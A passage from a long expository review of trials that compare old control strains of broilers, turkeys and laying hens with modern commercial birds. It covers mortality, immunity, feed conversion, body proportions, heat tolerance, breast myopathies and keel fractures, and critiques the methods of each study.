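It helped that breeders can X-ray a live chicken before deciding whether to breed from it. They can score femoral head necrosis, in which the top of the thigh bone breaks down, only in a dead bird, so they have to judge a breeding candidate by its siblings. This defect changed little despite its higher heritability of 0.26 to 0.30, though selection against it also started later. Siegel and colleagues report all these trends in genetic standard deviations, not percentages of affected birds, so their results cannot be compared directly with the 48.6 percent of 1991.

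### Deaths

By 42 days in the 1991 trial, 9.1 percent of the modern Arbor Acres birds and 3.3 percent of the old birds had died. Most deaths among the old birds occurred before 21 days. The modern birds died throughout the trial, but mostly after 21 days, from flip-overs and ascites. A flip-over is the sudden death of an apparently healthy bird, often found on its back. Ascites develops when a bird cannot supply its body with enough oxygen. Its heart begins to fail and fluid collects in its belly.

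The 1957 birds that died tended to do so in their first weeks, as frail chicks would. Most deaths among the modern birds came later, when they were gaining about 68 grams a day, which is evidence against the idea that modern chicks are simply frailer.

The reason may be that the modern birds' hearts and lungs made up a smaller share of their body weight, as Havenstein and colleagues (1994) found in *Carcass Composition and Yield of 1991 vs 1957 Broilers*. The modern birds also had more breast meat and more fat. This doesn't by itself prove that the organs were inadequate, since extra muscle and fat would reduce their share of body weight even if they were large enough. According to Cahaner, Havenstein's team concluded that selection had sped up growth without a matching improvement in the heart and lungs. Cahaner himself disputes that the genes for fast growth make birds susceptible to ascites.

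Cahaner also gives different death rates for the 1991 trial: 14.1 percent for the modern birds, mainly from ascites, and 2.8 percent for the old birds, with no ascites. A longer observation period cannot explain both differences, because the old strain's cumulative death rate could not fall from 3.3 to 2.8 percent as the birds aged. He may be describing only the birds on modern feed, since he reports that the old birds gained 19 grams a day between three and six weeks, whereas on the 1957 feed they gained about 15.

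If that is right, the gap between the strains was 11.3 percentage points on the modern feed, compared with 5.8 points in the overall figures. Modern feed would then have increased the harm from the modern genes, as it did with the leg defect. But Cahaner doesn't state the age up to which he counted deaths, and counting to a later age would also raise the modern birds' figure.

The old strain's mortality was again lower in the 2001 trial. Both trials compare birds of equal age, but farmers slaughter them by weight. A modern bird that reaches market weight at 32 days misses part of the period in which the extra deaths occurred, while an old bird would need more than three months to reach the same weight. The difference in mortality per bird sold may therefore be smaller than the difference at 42 days.

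### Immune responses

Havenstein's group also tested whether selection for growth had weakened the immune system. In *A comparison of the immune performance of a 1991 commercial broiler* (1994), Qureshi and Havenstein measured antibodies against sheep red blood cells, which are harmless but foreign to a chicken. They also tested macrophages, cells that swallow microbes and debris, and natural killer cells, which destroy infected or cancerous cells. In *A comparison of the immune response of a 2001 commercial broiler* (2003), Cheema, Qureshi and Havenstein repeated some of these tests with the Ross 308. They added a test of T cells, which direct and carry out much of the immune response, by measuring the swelling that a bean protein caused in the web between a bird's toes.

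| Measure | 1991 broiler and old strain | 2001 broiler and old strain |
|---|---|---|
| Antibodies against sheep cells | Old strain higher | Old strain higher for much of the trial |
| Swelling of the toe web | Not reported | Modern strain higher |
| Cells gathering at an inflammation | Similar | Modern strain higher |
| Share of macrophages that swallowed sheep cells | Not reported separately | Similar |
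| Sheep cells swallowed per macrophage | Not reported separately | Modern strain higher |
| Natural killer cell activity | Present in more of the modern birds | Not reported |

Antibody production was the only measure on which the old strain did better in both trials. In 1991, the old males on 1957 feed made more antibodies than any other group. Qureshi and Havenstein concluded that selection had harmed antibody production but had little or no effect on macrophages and natural killer cells. Cheema and colleagues agreed about antibodies, but found that the T-cell and inflammatory responses had become stronger. In their trial, feed did not consistently affect the differences between strains.

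Two accounts of the 2001 birds give different results for nitrite, a by-product of a chemical that macrophages use to kill microbes. Cheema and colleagues found that macrophages from the two strains produced similar amounts. A master's thesis from the same university, *A Comparison of the Immune Performance of Commercial Growth Selected Broiler Genotypes* (2003), describes what appears to be the same experiment but reports that macrophages from the Ross broilers produced more.

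The thesis also includes a separate comparison of four commercial strains, which gives reason to doubt that the antibody difference is typical of modern broilers. A Cobb strain had more persistent antibodies than the Ross 308, while the Ross 308 had the stronger T-cell response. The old strain differed from the Ross 308 in a similar way. Part of what looks like an effect of fifty years of selection may therefore be peculiar to the Ross 308.

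Later research supports this. *The influence of genetic background versus commercial breeding programs on chicken immunocompetence* compared the Ross 308 and the Cobb 500 with three indigenous chicken populations and found no consistent difference in immunocompetence between commercial and indigenous birds. The Cobb 500 responded much like the indigenous chickens. The indigenous populations are not the ancestors of modern broilers, so they cannot replace a control strain, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on which modern strain researchers choose.

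The health effects of these differences are also unclear. The birds were tested with sheep cells and bean protein rather than a chicken disease, and a bird that makes fewer antibodies against sheep cells may still survive an infection. A stronger inflammatory response can help a bird fight microbes but can also damage its own tissue. To find out whether modern broilers are more vulnerable, researchers would have to expose both strains to the same disease and compare how many birds fall ill.

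### From 1991 to 2001

The two trials can't safely be treated as a time series with points at 1957, 1991 and 2001, because the old birds' results differed between trials. These birds came from the same strain and ate a 1957 diet both times, so their results should have stayed about the same.

| At 42 days | 1991 trial | 2001 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, modern birds on modern feed | 2,132 g | 2,672 g |
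| Weight, old birds on 1957 feed | 508 g | 539 g |
| Modern weight divided by old weight | 4.20 | 4.96 |
| Feed conversion, modern birds on modern feed | 2.04 | 1.62 |
| Feed conversion, old birds on 1957 feed | 3.00 | 2.34 |
| Modern ratio divided by old ratio | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The modern birds of 2001 were 25 percent heavier than those of 1991. The old birds were also 6 percent heavier in the second trial, so growing conditions may have been somewhat better. The modern birds' weight rose by about 18 percent relative to that of the old birds. Breeders and feed companies had continued to make broilers grow faster.

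Relative to the old strain, the broilers of 2001 converted feed no more efficiently than those of 1991. The modern birds' feed conversion ratio fell by 21 percent between the trials, but the old birds' ratio fell by 22 percent.

That doesn't prove that efficiency had stopped improving. If the old birds' ratio fell because they spilled less mash in the second trial, modern birds on pellets would have gained little from this, and dividing by the old birds' ratio would hide real progress. But a warmer building could have helped both groups, which would make the division a fair correction. The old birds' figures show that something changed between the trials, but we can't tell from them what it was.

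Estimates of genetic progress also depend on the feed. On the 1957 diet, the Arbor Acres birds weighed about 3.5 times as much as the old birds in 1991, and the Ross broilers weighed 3.9 times as much in 2001, an increase of about 13 percent. On the modern diets, the ratio rose by roughly a third, from about 3.4 to 4.6. However, the modern diet differed between the two trials, and the old birds responded much less to the 2001 diet.

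Even the 13 percent is not purely the effect of ten years of breeding, because the modern birds came from different commercial strains. An Arbor Acres bird of 2001 might have been lighter or heavier than the Ross 308. With only one strain for each year, the trials can't separate a difference between strains from a change over time.

Modern birds died at 2.8 times the old strain's rate in 1991 and at about twice the rate in 2001. Selection for healthier birds may have narrowed the gap, but so may the choice of strain, chance, or a warmer building. Cahaner describes an experiment at high altitude in which ascites killed 44.2 percent of freely fed male broilers in a cold house and 13.3 percent at normal temperatures. A modest difference in heating between the North Carolina trials could have changed the modern birds' mortality while hardly affecting the old birds, which are much less prone to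 ascites. To measure what breeders changed between 1991 and 2001, the researchers would have needed to raise modern birds from both years together in one building.

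## Broiler strains from several decades compared at once

Comparing one old strain with one modern strain measures how much broilers have changed, but not when. Adding a strain from in between can show whether a trait changed steadily, early or late, if all the birds are raised together. It can also help narrow down the cause. Suppose the in-between birds already grow twice as fast as the old ones but lack a defect that modern birds have. In that case, doubling the growth rate was not enough to cause the defect, and researchers should look at what breeders changed later.

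### Three strains in Alberta

At the University of Alberta, Carney and her colleagues Brenda Schneider and Martin Zuidhof raised 180 chicks each of the university's 1957 strain, its 1978 strain and the Ross 308 of 2005. Each strain had four pens, with males and females together. All the chicks had parents aged 46 weeks and ate the same modern diets for 56 days. Twice a week from day 21, the researchers dissected eight birds of each strain.

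| | 1957 strain | 1978 strain | Ross 308 (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at about six weeks | 586 g | 1,205 g | 2,787 g |
| Feed conversion ratio to 42 days | 2.88 | 1.90 | 1.67 |
| Breast meat as a share of live weight at 41 days | 10.9% | 11.1% | 19.0% |

Body weight increased by about 3.5 percent a year between the first two strains and 3.2 percent a year between the last two. The yearly increase therefore slowed slightly in percentage terms, but it roughly doubled in grams, from about 30 to 59.

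Breast yield changed only after 1978. In the 21 years before that, broilers doubled in weight while the breast stayed at about 11 percent of the body. Carney explains that breeders used to judge the shape of the whole carcass because people bought whole birds. They began to select for breast meat when the market moved to pieces and processed products. In the United States, whole birds fell from 83 percent of broilers sold in 1962 to 11 percent in 2005.

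In the North Carolina trials, the main breast muscle's share of the body at 43 days was 25 percent higher in Arbor Acres males of 1991 than in males of the old strain, and 38 percent higher in females. In Alberta, the share rose by 79 percent in males and 85 percent in females from 1957 to 2005. More than half of the rise therefore seems to have come after 1991, although the North Carolina and Alberta trials used different commercial strains.

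The 1978 strain only approximates the commercial broilers of its day. Ottawa's geneticists made two strains then, one from lines that supply the fathers of commercial broilers and one from lines that supply the mothers. Accounts differ on which one Alberta used. Breeders select the mothers' lines partly for egg production, so a strain made from those would probably be lighter than a commercial broiler of 1978. The difference may be small. *Fatty Acid Composition and Regulatory Gene Expression in Late-Term Embryos* (2020) gives a six-week weight of about 1.13 kilograms for the Cobb 500 of 1980, close to the 1978 strain's 1.2 kilograms, though the Cobb birds ate the feed of their time.

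### Wasted feed

Feed conversion seems to have improved mostly before 1978. The ratio fell by 0.98 between the 1957 and 1978 strains and by 0.23 between the 1978 strain and the Ross 308. The researchers describe the total change as a 50 percent reduction, but a fall from 2.88 to 1.67 is 42 percent.

But the 1957 birds wasted feed, which the ratio counts as eaten. In their second week, they used 3.64 grams of feed for each gram they gained. The researchers switched from crumbles to pellets on day 14, and the birds' weekly ratio then fell, reaching 2.53 in the sixth week. In the other two strains the ratio rose with age, as expected, because a larger bird needs more energy to maintain its body. The trial's weights and cumulative ratios imply sixth-week ratios of about 2.1 for the 1978 strain and 2.0 for the Ross 308. The gap between the oldest and newest strains was then less than half of the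 1.2 measured over the whole six weeks.

Results from the University of Arkansas suggest that wasted feed can also distort when feed conversion appears to have improved. *Effect of Cyclic Heat Stress on Feeding-Related Hypothalamic Neuropeptides* (Brugaletta, Greene and colleagues, 2021) reports 56-day feed conversion ratios for males of three strains: 2.08 for the Athens-Canadian strain, 1.89 for a random-bred strain from 1995 and 1.56 for one from 2015. Most of the improvement therefore came after 1995 (0.33, compared with 0.19 before). Alberta's 1957 strain, which shares its ancestry with the Athens-Canadian birds, had a ratio of 2.85 at the same age. Sex and differences between the two flocks may explain part of that gap. If wasted feed explains most of it, much of the early improvement in Alberta came from a change in how birds eat rather than in how well they use what they swallow.

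The Alberta researchers also calculated residual feed intake, the energy that birds consume beyond what their body weight and growth would predict. The 1957 strain consumed 14 kilocalories a day more than predicted, again partly through waste. The 1978 strain and the Ross 308 did not differ significantly. The Ross 308 seems to convert feed better because it grows faster and so uses less energy on maintenance for each gram gained.

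All three strains ate diets designed for the Ross 308, so the trial measured genetic differences only under modern conditions. It could not have shown whether a harm depended partly on the feed, as tibial dyschondroplasia did in North Carolina.

### Separating proportions from size

A chicken's proportions change as it grows. If researchers compare birds of equal age, they can't tell whether a modern bird has different proportions from an old one or is simply further along the same path. The allometric curve separates the two:

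y = ax^b

Here y is the weight of a body part and x is the weight of the whole, which in Alberta meant the carcass without its organs. The researchers estimate the constants a and b from the dissected birds. As a bird grows, the part's share of the body stays the same if b is 1, rises if b is above 1, and falls if b is below 1.

The gut shows why this matters. At 56 days, it made up 9.0 percent of live weight in the 1957 strain and 5.2 percent in the Ross 308. That looks like a large loss, but the curves for the gut have an exponent of roughly 0.65. Using live weight for simplicity:

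1. The Ross 308 was about 4.6 times as heavy as the 1957 strain.
2. If both strains followed the same curve, its gut would be 4.6^0.65 = 2.7 times as heavy.
3. The gut's share of the body would then be 2.7 / 4.6 = 0.59 times the old share.
4. That gives 0.59 × 9.0 = 5.3 percent, almost exactly what the researchers found.

To test for a change in proportions, the researchers fitted a separate curve to each of two strains and then a single curve to both. If the single curve fitted significantly worse, they concluded that the proportions had changed. The single curve did not fit significantly worse for the gut.

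The curve for the main breast muscle shifted sharply upward after 1978. In a female with a 600-gram carcass, the fitted curves give about 50 grams of this muscle in the 1957 strain, 47 in the 1978 strain and 71 in the Ross 308. Males and females of the 1957 strain had similar breast yields, but in the two later strains females had more breast for their size than males. Nobody selected for this sex difference, and it is probably harmless.

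Relative to the body, the liver was larger in the 1978 strain than in the 1957 strain, and larger still in the 2005 strain, Ross 308. The heart was also relatively larger in the 1978 strain than in the 1957 strain, but its relative size did not differ significantly between Ross 308 and the 1957 strain.

The method is less reliable when strains differ so much in size. Between the first and last dissections, the 1957 birds grew from roughly 210 to 910 grams on average, and the Ross 308 from roughly 830 to 4,200 grams. These ranges barely overlap, so comparing the two strains' curves assumes that the formula holds well beyond the sizes observed in each. The 1978 birds, at roughly 410 to 1,800 grams, overlap with both, so an intermediate strain helps link the other two in size as well as in date.

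### Hearts in Delaware and Georgia

In Delaware, Schmidt, Persia and colleagues (2009) raised 120 males each of the modern Ross 708 and a heritage line from Illinois for *Comparison of a modern broiler line and a heritage line unselected since the 1950s*. Among birds weighing about 500 to 1,200 grams, hearts averaged 5.3 grams in the Ross birds and 6.6 grams in the heritage birds. Between days 14 and 21, the heart fell from 0.77 to 0.60 percent of the Ross birds' body weight, while the breast's share kept rising. The researchers suggest that selection may have diverted resources from the heart to the breast. The timing is consistent with this, but the two lines differ in many ways, so comparing them can't establish it.

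Unlike Alberta's comparison of its oldest and newest strains, the Delaware comparison had plenty of birds of equal weight in both lines, but its old line is a weakness. The heritage birds weighed 1,047 grams at 35 days, more than twice as much as Alberta's 1957 strain at the same age, so the modern birds were only 1.7 times as heavy as the old ones in Delaware, compared with about 4.6 times in Alberta. Better conditions in Delaware are unlikely to explain the heritage birds' weight, because the modern birds there were lighter than Alberta's. The heritage birds were a cross between two lines that keepers had inbred since the late 1940s, and such crosses often grow better than either parent line. So two flocks that both represent the 1950s can give very different estimates of what breeders have changed since.

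The estimates for breast meat agree much better. The breast made up 9 percent of the heritage birds' weight at five weeks and 18 percent of the Ross 708's. In Georgia, Collins and colleagues raised the Athens-Canadian strain beside the Cobb 500 of 2012 and found that breast muscle made up 12.5 percent of the Athens-Canadian birds' live weight and 25 percent of the Cobb birds'. The Cobb birds also had relatively smaller hearts and lungs, but the researchers compared birds of the same age, so some of this difference could come from size alone, as with the gut.

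None of the Athens-Canadian birds in Georgia died during the ten-week trial. Among the Cobb birds, mortality was 4.1 percent by six weeks and 9.3 percent by ten, so slaughter at six weeks would have avoided more than half of the deaths. The Cobb birds' relative weight fell with age, from about 4.8 times that of the Athens-Canadian birds to 3.7 times, because the Athens-Canadian birds still had much of their growth ahead of them at six weeks.

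### Abdominal fat

Of the traits measured in Alberta, abdominal fat depends most on which old strain serves as the baseline. Relative to body size, the researchers found:

- The 1978 birds had more abdominal fat than the 1957 birds (p < 0.0001).
- The 2005 birds had less than the 1978 birds (p = 0.05).
- The 2005 birds had more than the 1957 birds (p = 0.03).

Fat in broilers rose between 1957 and 1978, then fell part of the way back by 2005, though the evidence for the fall is borderline. The researchers concluded that commercial selection had reduced fat, but their results support this only for the period after 1978.

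A plausible reason is that selection for weight at first favoured birds with large appetites, which stored some of the extra energy as fat. Putting on a gram of fat takes a bird about 9.2 kilocalories. A gram of lean tissue takes less than half as much, because it consists of protein, which takes 4.1 kilocalories a gram, and water, which takes none. Once breeders gave more priority to feed conversion and breast yield, they would have favoured leaner birds.

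Even the increase since 1957 is uncertain. The fitted curve for males of the 1957 strain has an exponent of 5.7, which means that a bird's abdominal fat would increase 52-fold when its carcass doubled in weight. That is hardly credible, so the curve probably reflects scattered measurements of very small fat pads.

The Georgia results don't support a reduction since the 1950s either. The fat pad made up 1.6 percent of the Cobb birds' weight and 0.7 percent of the Athens-Canadian birds', but its share normally rises as a chicken grows. If fat pad weight rises with body weight to the power of 1.5, near the lower end of the Alberta estimates for the two later strains, the fat pad's share would be about 2.2 times as large in a bird 4.7 times as heavy, which would account for nearly all of the difference. Modern broilers are clearly fatter than the old ones at the same age, but it is much less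 certain that they are fatter at the same size.

### Heat tolerance

The Arkansas researchers added a fourth population, the jungle fowl, which represents the wild ancestor of domestic chickens. *Effects of Cyclic Chronic Heat Stress on the Expression of Nutrient Transporters* describes how they made their 2015 strain by randomly mating four commercial crosses from three breeding companies for five generations. The strain therefore depends less on one company's bird than the modern birds in the other comparisons do.

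The team raised 150 males of each population in climate-controlled chambers. From day 29, half of the chambers stayed at 25°C, and the others heated up to 36°C for eight or nine hours a day. Brugaletta and colleagues give the results at 56 days:

| | Weight at 25°C | Weight with daily heat | Change in weight | Change in feed intake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jungle fowl | 0.88 kg | 0.86 kg | −2% | +1% |
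| Athens-Canadian | 0.97 kg | 0.94 kg | −3% | −5% |
| 1995 strain | 3.19 kg | 2.95 kg | −8% | −9% |
| 2015 strain | 5.01 kg | 4.46 kg | −11% | −9% |

Heat significantly reduced weight and feed intake in the two newer strains but not in the two older ones. The 1995 strain already showed much of the loss. The brain's appetite genes explained little of this, as the activity of the main ones hardly differed between strains or temperatures.

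The trial cannot establish that the old birds are as tolerant of heat as these figures suggest. Each group had only three pens, and the reported standard error of an average weight was 0.04 kilograms. The difference between two averages then has a standard error of about 0.06 kilograms, or 6 percent of an Athens-Canadian bird's weight. If heat had actually reduced these birds' weight by 11 percent, as it did in the 2015 strain, the trial could easily have missed it. The error may be smaller for light birds, since the published figure covers all the groups together.

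*Influences of Thermal Stress During Three Weeks Before Market Age on Histology* (2022), a trial with Thai chickens, reports that heat reduced body weight by 13 percent in commercial broilers, 11 percent in crossbreds and 12 percent in native birds. Heat reduced breast weight more in the commercial birds, by 28 percent compared with 13 percent in the native birds. Native chickens are not a control strain, but the result shows that slow-growing birds don't always escape the effects of heat.

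Body temperature gives clearer evidence of a difference. In *Intestinal Barrier Integrity in Heat-Stressed Modern Broilers*, Tabler, Greene and colleagues (2020) exposed the same four populations to 36°C for two hours at 29 days of age. Within about an hour, sensors in the birds recorded a rise of 0.5 to 1°C in the 1995 and 2015 strains, but no significant rise in the Athens-Canadian birds or jungle fowl. To test for gut damage, Tabler and colleagues gave some birds a fluorescent substance by mouth and measured how much reached the blood. Heat increased this leakage only in the two newer strains.

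Much of this sensitivity may come from the birds' size. Surface area grows more slowly than weight, so a 5-kilogram bird has roughly 40 percent less surface per kilogram through which to shed heat than a 1-kilogram bird of the same shape. Selection would still be responsible, because it made the birds large so early in life, but farmers could reduce the harm by slaughtering them at a lower weight. That would not help if modern birds also coped worse with heat at the same weight. Comparing the strains at equal weight would distinguish these explanations. Testing Alberta's 1978 strain in the same chambers could also show whether the sensitivity had appeared by then.

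### Breast muscle disease

Muscle diseases of the breast appear to be a recent harm. Researchers first reported white striping in 2009, wooden breast (also called woody breast) in 2014 and spaghetti meat, in which the muscle fibres separate, in 2016, according to *The hypoxia-inducible factor 1 pathway plays a critical role in the development* (2023). All three reports followed the large rise in breast yield. But the diseases may have existed before they were reported, because mild cases may have gone unnoticed while most people bought whole birds.

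The diseases are now common. Hoque, Owens and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Muscle Fiber Growth and the Emergence of Muscle Myopathies*, cite one estimate that 30.8 percent of commercial broilers have wooden breast at 35 days. In a separate survey of 9,200 fillets, 70.5 percent had a moderate form and 11.8 percent a severe one. The diseases' effect on living birds is less clear. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* (2024) describes one study that linked wooden breast to impaired walking and another that found no link in birds with slight walking problems.

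Hoque and colleagues also report heritabilities of only 0.02 to 0.10 for wooden breast in commercial broilers. Breeding could still be a major cause of the disease, because heritability describes only differences among birds within one population. If every modern broiler carries genes for a large breast, those genes explain none of the differences between modern broilers, even if the disease would not occur without them. Archived strains are useful because they lack many of the changes that modern birds share.

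Some of this research compares muscle stem cells, which help muscle grow after hatching and repair it after damage. In *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*, Yimiletey, Velleman and Yu (2026) describe an experiment in which cells from a modern commercial line multiplied less and formed less muscle than cells from a random-bred line of the 1990s. Weaker repair could help explain why scar tissue replaces muscle in wooden breast.

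Yimiletey and colleagues also report results that complicate this explanation, from two lines selected for high and low body weight. The heavy line's stem cells performed worse than the light line's at five and eight weeks of age, but better in five-day-old chicks. The weakness may therefore develop as the muscle grows, and could be a consequence of its size as much as a cause of disease. Counting cases of wooden breast in the 1957, 1978, 1995 and 2015 strains, at equal ages and again at equal weights, would more directly test when the disease appeared and whether it depends on size alone.

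## Turkeys and laying hens

Breeders have selected turkeys, like broilers, for fast growth and meat, so similar harms would not be surprising. Laying hens are a harder case because breeders select them for eggs, modern hens are smaller than those of 1950, and the damage may take most of a year to appear.

### Turkeys of 1966 and 2003

Havenstein and his colleagues applied their broiler design to turkeys in work published in 2007. The old birds came from RBC2, a random-bred strain founded in 1966 and kept at Ohio State University. The modern birds hatched in 2003, and the researchers used diets typical of 1966 and 2003. A companion study, *A comparison of the immune response of 2003 commercial turkeys* (2007), used equal numbers of modern birds from the Nicholas, British United Turkeys of America and Hybrid commercial strains, so its result depends less on one company's bird than the broiler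 results do.

At all four slaughter ages, the 2003 turkeys weighed about twice as much as the 1966 strain. Havenstein gives the yearly gains in Lohmann Information (2006), a breeding company's journal. Multiplying them by 37 years gives the total gains:

| Age | Males, per year | Males, total | Females, per year | Females, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 days | 186 g | 6.9 kg | 163 g | 6.0 kg |
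| 140 days | 208 g | 7.7 kg | 177 g | 6.5 kg |
| 168 days | 227 g | 8.4 kg | 186 g | 6.9 kg |
| 196 days | 240 g | 8.9 kg | 204 g | 7.5 kg |

How much of this is due to breeding depends on which feeds the figures compare. Hot Air's *Turkeys are twice as big as they were in 1960* (2017) gives average weights of 33 pounds for the modern females and 16.3 pounds for the old ones, and says both ate the same diet. The difference is about 205 grams a year, which matches the table's figure for females at 196 days. If the diets were the same, that gain is due to breeding alone, but Hot Air is a political blog and a weak source for a detail like diet.

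Farm figures in Lohmann Information provide a partial check on the trial. Commercial males weighed 8.0 kilograms at 18 weeks in 1966 and 15.2 kilograms in 2003, a gain of 195 grams a year. Interpolating between the trial's figures for 112 and 140 days gives 197 grams a year, so the farm and trial figures agree well at that age.

The farm and trial weights agree less well at later ages. On farms in 1966, males reached 15.9 kilograms at 220 days. In the trial, males of the 1966 strain weighed only about 11 kilograms at 196 days, and they could hardly have gained another 5 kilograms in 24 days. Linear interpolation between the two farm figures for 1966 gives a weight of about 14 kilograms for commercial males at 196 days. With that weight as the baseline, the gain by 2003 would be about 6 kilograms instead of 8.9.

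RBC2 may have been lighter than commercial turkeys from the start, or it may have declined since, which Hill warned can happen to control strains. The farm figures may also come from better-fed birds. RBC2 represents the turkeys of 1966, but it is not necessarily the direct ancestor of any of the three commercial strains. If those strains' real ancestors were heavier than RBC2, the trial's estimate of progress since 1966 includes that older difference.

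Weight increased more slowly in turkeys than in broilers. Turkeys doubled in weight over 37 years, a rise of about 1.9 percent a year, compared with 3.7 percent for broilers at 42 days in the 2001 trial. Edible carcass yield rose by 6.5 percent in turkeys and by 12 to 14 percent in broilers.

Feed conversion also improved greatly. Males of 2003 reached 11 kilograms at 98 days with a feed conversion ratio of 2.13, while males of the 1966 strain took 196 days and had a ratio of 4.21. At those ratios, the modern bird would eat about 23 kilograms of feed and the old one 46. On farms, however, the ratio up to 18 weeks improved by only 16 percent, partly because the farm figure compares birds of equal age, and the modern bird's greater weight at that age offsets part of its advantage.

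### Immunity and legs in turkeys

Selection seems to have damaged immunity less in turkeys than in broilers. The old broilers made more antibodies against sheep blood cells than the modern ones, but the companion study found no difference in total antibodies against these cells between old and modern strains of young turkeys. The old turkeys had more IgG, the main antibody in a repeat response, a week after a second injection (p = 0.02). In a test of macrophages, the modern turkeys cleared carbon particles from their blood faster (p = 0.02).

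These differences resemble the broiler results, with slightly weaker antibodies and more active macrophages in the modern birds. But the researchers ran several tests, so a single result at p = 0.02 is not strong evidence. They concluded that selection had not worsened most of the measures. They tested the birds before sexual maturity, so the result may not hold for breeding turkeys.

Growth and walking ability appear to conflict genetically in modern turkeys. *Genetic Study of the Relationships Between Growth and Walking Ability in Turkeys*, a University of Georgia thesis, estimates that walking ability in a commercial population has a heritability of 0.25 and a genetic correlation with growth of between −0.35 and −0.45. If breeders selected only for growth, walking ability would therefore decline by roughly 0.4 genetic standard deviations for each genetic standard deviation gained in growth.

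Projecting this back to 1966 would be risky. The thesis also found signs that the relationship is not linear, so it may have been weaker or stronger in lighter birds. Breeders can select for walking ability at the same time, as the thesis recommends. Feed may matter too. Canadian Poultry Magazine advises farmers to add organic trace minerals to starter diets to reduce later leg problems in modern turkeys.

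Growth rate is also a poor predictor of leg problems among slower-growing strains. *Suitability of Slower Growing Commercial Turkey Strains for Organic Husbandry* compared Kelly, Hockenhull Bronze and Hockenhull Black turkeys, which gained 111, 101 and 84 grams a day, according to *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm*. Kelly turkeys had more abnormal leg positions than Hockenhull Black, the slowest-growing strain, but walked better than Hockenhull Bronze. Leg position and walking ability evidently need to be scored separately.

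None of these three strains is a control strain, so they cannot show what selection has done since the 1960s. *Evolutions in Commercial Meat Poultry Breeding* describes control lines in meat-poultry breeding programmes that breeders have not developed since the 1970s or 1990s. Breeders already score turkeys' gait and X-ray their legs for tibial dyschondroplasia. A company with such a control line of turkeys could look for the effects of selection by using these tests on birds from the control line and a modern line, kept in the same building.

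### Why egg production is a different test

A broiler lives only about six weeks, so any harm must appear quickly. A hen starts to lay at five or six months and may continue for a year or more, so a comparison that ended when she began to lay would miss any damage from laying.

Laying eggs places a large demand on a hen's body. In *Phylogenic versus selection effects on growth development, egg laying and egg quality* (Lieboldt, Halle and colleagues, 2015), hens of a commercial White Leghorn line called WLA laid about 50 grams of egg a day between 23 and 74 weeks of age. That adds up to 18 kilograms, about 12 times a hen's own weight.

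Part of the calcium in each eggshell comes from the hen's skeleton. *The Role of Egg Production in the Etiology of Keel Bone Damage* (Eusemann, Patt and colleagues, 2020) describes how this might weaken her bones. When a hen matures, her bone-building cells switch from structural bone, which bears weight, to medullary bone, a weaker tissue that stores calcium. Her body goes on breaking down structural bone but may not replace it until she stops laying. Birds that stop laying to sit on a clutch give their bones time to recover, but breeders have selected commercial hens to lay almost without a break.

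Laying hens often break their keel, the ridge of the breastbone. Eusemann and colleagues cite studies in which up to 97 percent of the hens in a flock had a keel fracture, and they think the fractures are probably painful. A hen can live and lay for months with a broken keel, so counting eggs or deaths would not reveal the harm.

### Leghorns from several decades

North Carolina State University has tested laying hens since 1958. Anderson, Havenstein and colleagues (2013) count 37 tests in 53 years, and *NCLPMT 1958 2009 Historical Summary* (Anderson and Havenstein, 2012) records the programme's several changes of name and director. Each test can fairly compare the strains entered in it, but a trend across tests has the same weakness as farm records.

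Jones, Anderson and Davis (2001, *The effects of genetic selection on production parameters*) avoided this problem by using Ottawa Control Strains 5, 7 and 10, which they kept in the same cage house as a 1993 commercial Leghorn, the H&N "Nick Chick". They recorded eggs, feed and deaths every day for two laying cycles, including the moult between them. The modern hens laid at the highest rate, produced the greatest daily weight of eggs and ate the most feed. They were also the lightest, and the older the strain, the heavier its hens were.

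Lohmann Information gives figures from a 1996 report by Anderson, which compared a 1993 commercial strain with the Ottawa strain of 1950:

| To 82 weeks of age | Ottawa strain, 1950 | Commercial strain, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs per hen housed | 267 | 344 |
| Average egg weight | 58.1 g | 65.0 g |

The daily weight of eggs rose by 43 percent, and the weight of eggs per kilogram of feed by 32 percent. More and larger eggs need more shell, but the modern hen has a smaller body to draw the calcium from.

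"Eggs per hen housed" is the number of eggs divided by the number of hens at the start, so a hen that dies early lowers the average. The extra 77 eggs could therefore reflect faster laying, better survival or both. Jones and colleagues found that the laying rate among living hens was highest in the modern strain, so faster laying must account for at least part of the gain.

Gowe and Gavora, working in Ottawa, compared three strains that represent commercial stocks between 1950 and 1970, and used laying tests for the following decade. They found that hens had begun to lay at an earlier age and kept up their output for longer after the peak. If laying does weaken bone, both changes could worsen the weakening, since the hen has less time to build structural bone before laying and fewer pauses in which to restore it.

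The Ottawa strains represent commercial layers of their time, so they are good stand-ins for the ancestors of modern hens. However, H&N may have bred its hens from other stocks, so some of the gap could come from differences between breeders. The cages also limit what these trials can show about bones. Keel fractures are more common in hens that can move about and collide with perches, so a strain with fragile bones might do well in a cage.

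### Keel fractures in two German lines

The most detailed evidence on keels comes from the Friedrich-Loeffler-Institut, Germany's federal institute for animal health. Eusemann and colleagues compared two purebred White Leghorn lines there, WLA and G11. The breeding company Lohmann Tierzucht selected WLA for egg production until 2012, and the institute has kept it without selection since then. The institute has kept G11 as a conservation flock since 1965. WLA hens lay about 320 eggs a year and G11 hens about 200.

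The chicks hatched on the same day and ate the same feed. At 11 weeks, the researchers moved 100 young hens of each line into one building, where they lived in floor pens of 50 with perches and a nest box. The researchers X-rayed each hen seven times between 13 and 61 weeks. The person who looked for fractures did not know which group each hen belonged to.

In each line, 38 hens received no treatment. Among those with usable X-rays, the share with a keel fracture was:

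| Age | WLA (about 320 eggs a year) | G11 (about 200 eggs a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 weeks | 0 of 36 | 0 of 24 |
| 33 weeks | 15 of 33 (45%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| 40 weeks | 23 of 36 (64%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |
| 50 weeks | 26 of 35 (74%) | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| 61 weeks | 20 of 26 (77%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |

A trial that ended at 27 weeks would have found no difference. Across all the hens, including those with hormone implants, the researchers estimated that the risk of fracture at any given time was 66 percent higher in WLA. They found no comparable pattern for deviations, in which the keel bends without breaking. Bent keels may come mainly from the pressure of perching.

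G11 is a close relative of WLA but not its ancestor. The lines may already have differed in bone strength in 1965, in which case later selection did not create the whole gap. Body weight also suggests that G11 is not simply an earlier version of WLA. In Germany the conserved G11 hens were lighter than the commercial WLA hens, whereas in North Carolina the older Ottawa strains were heavier than the modern hens.

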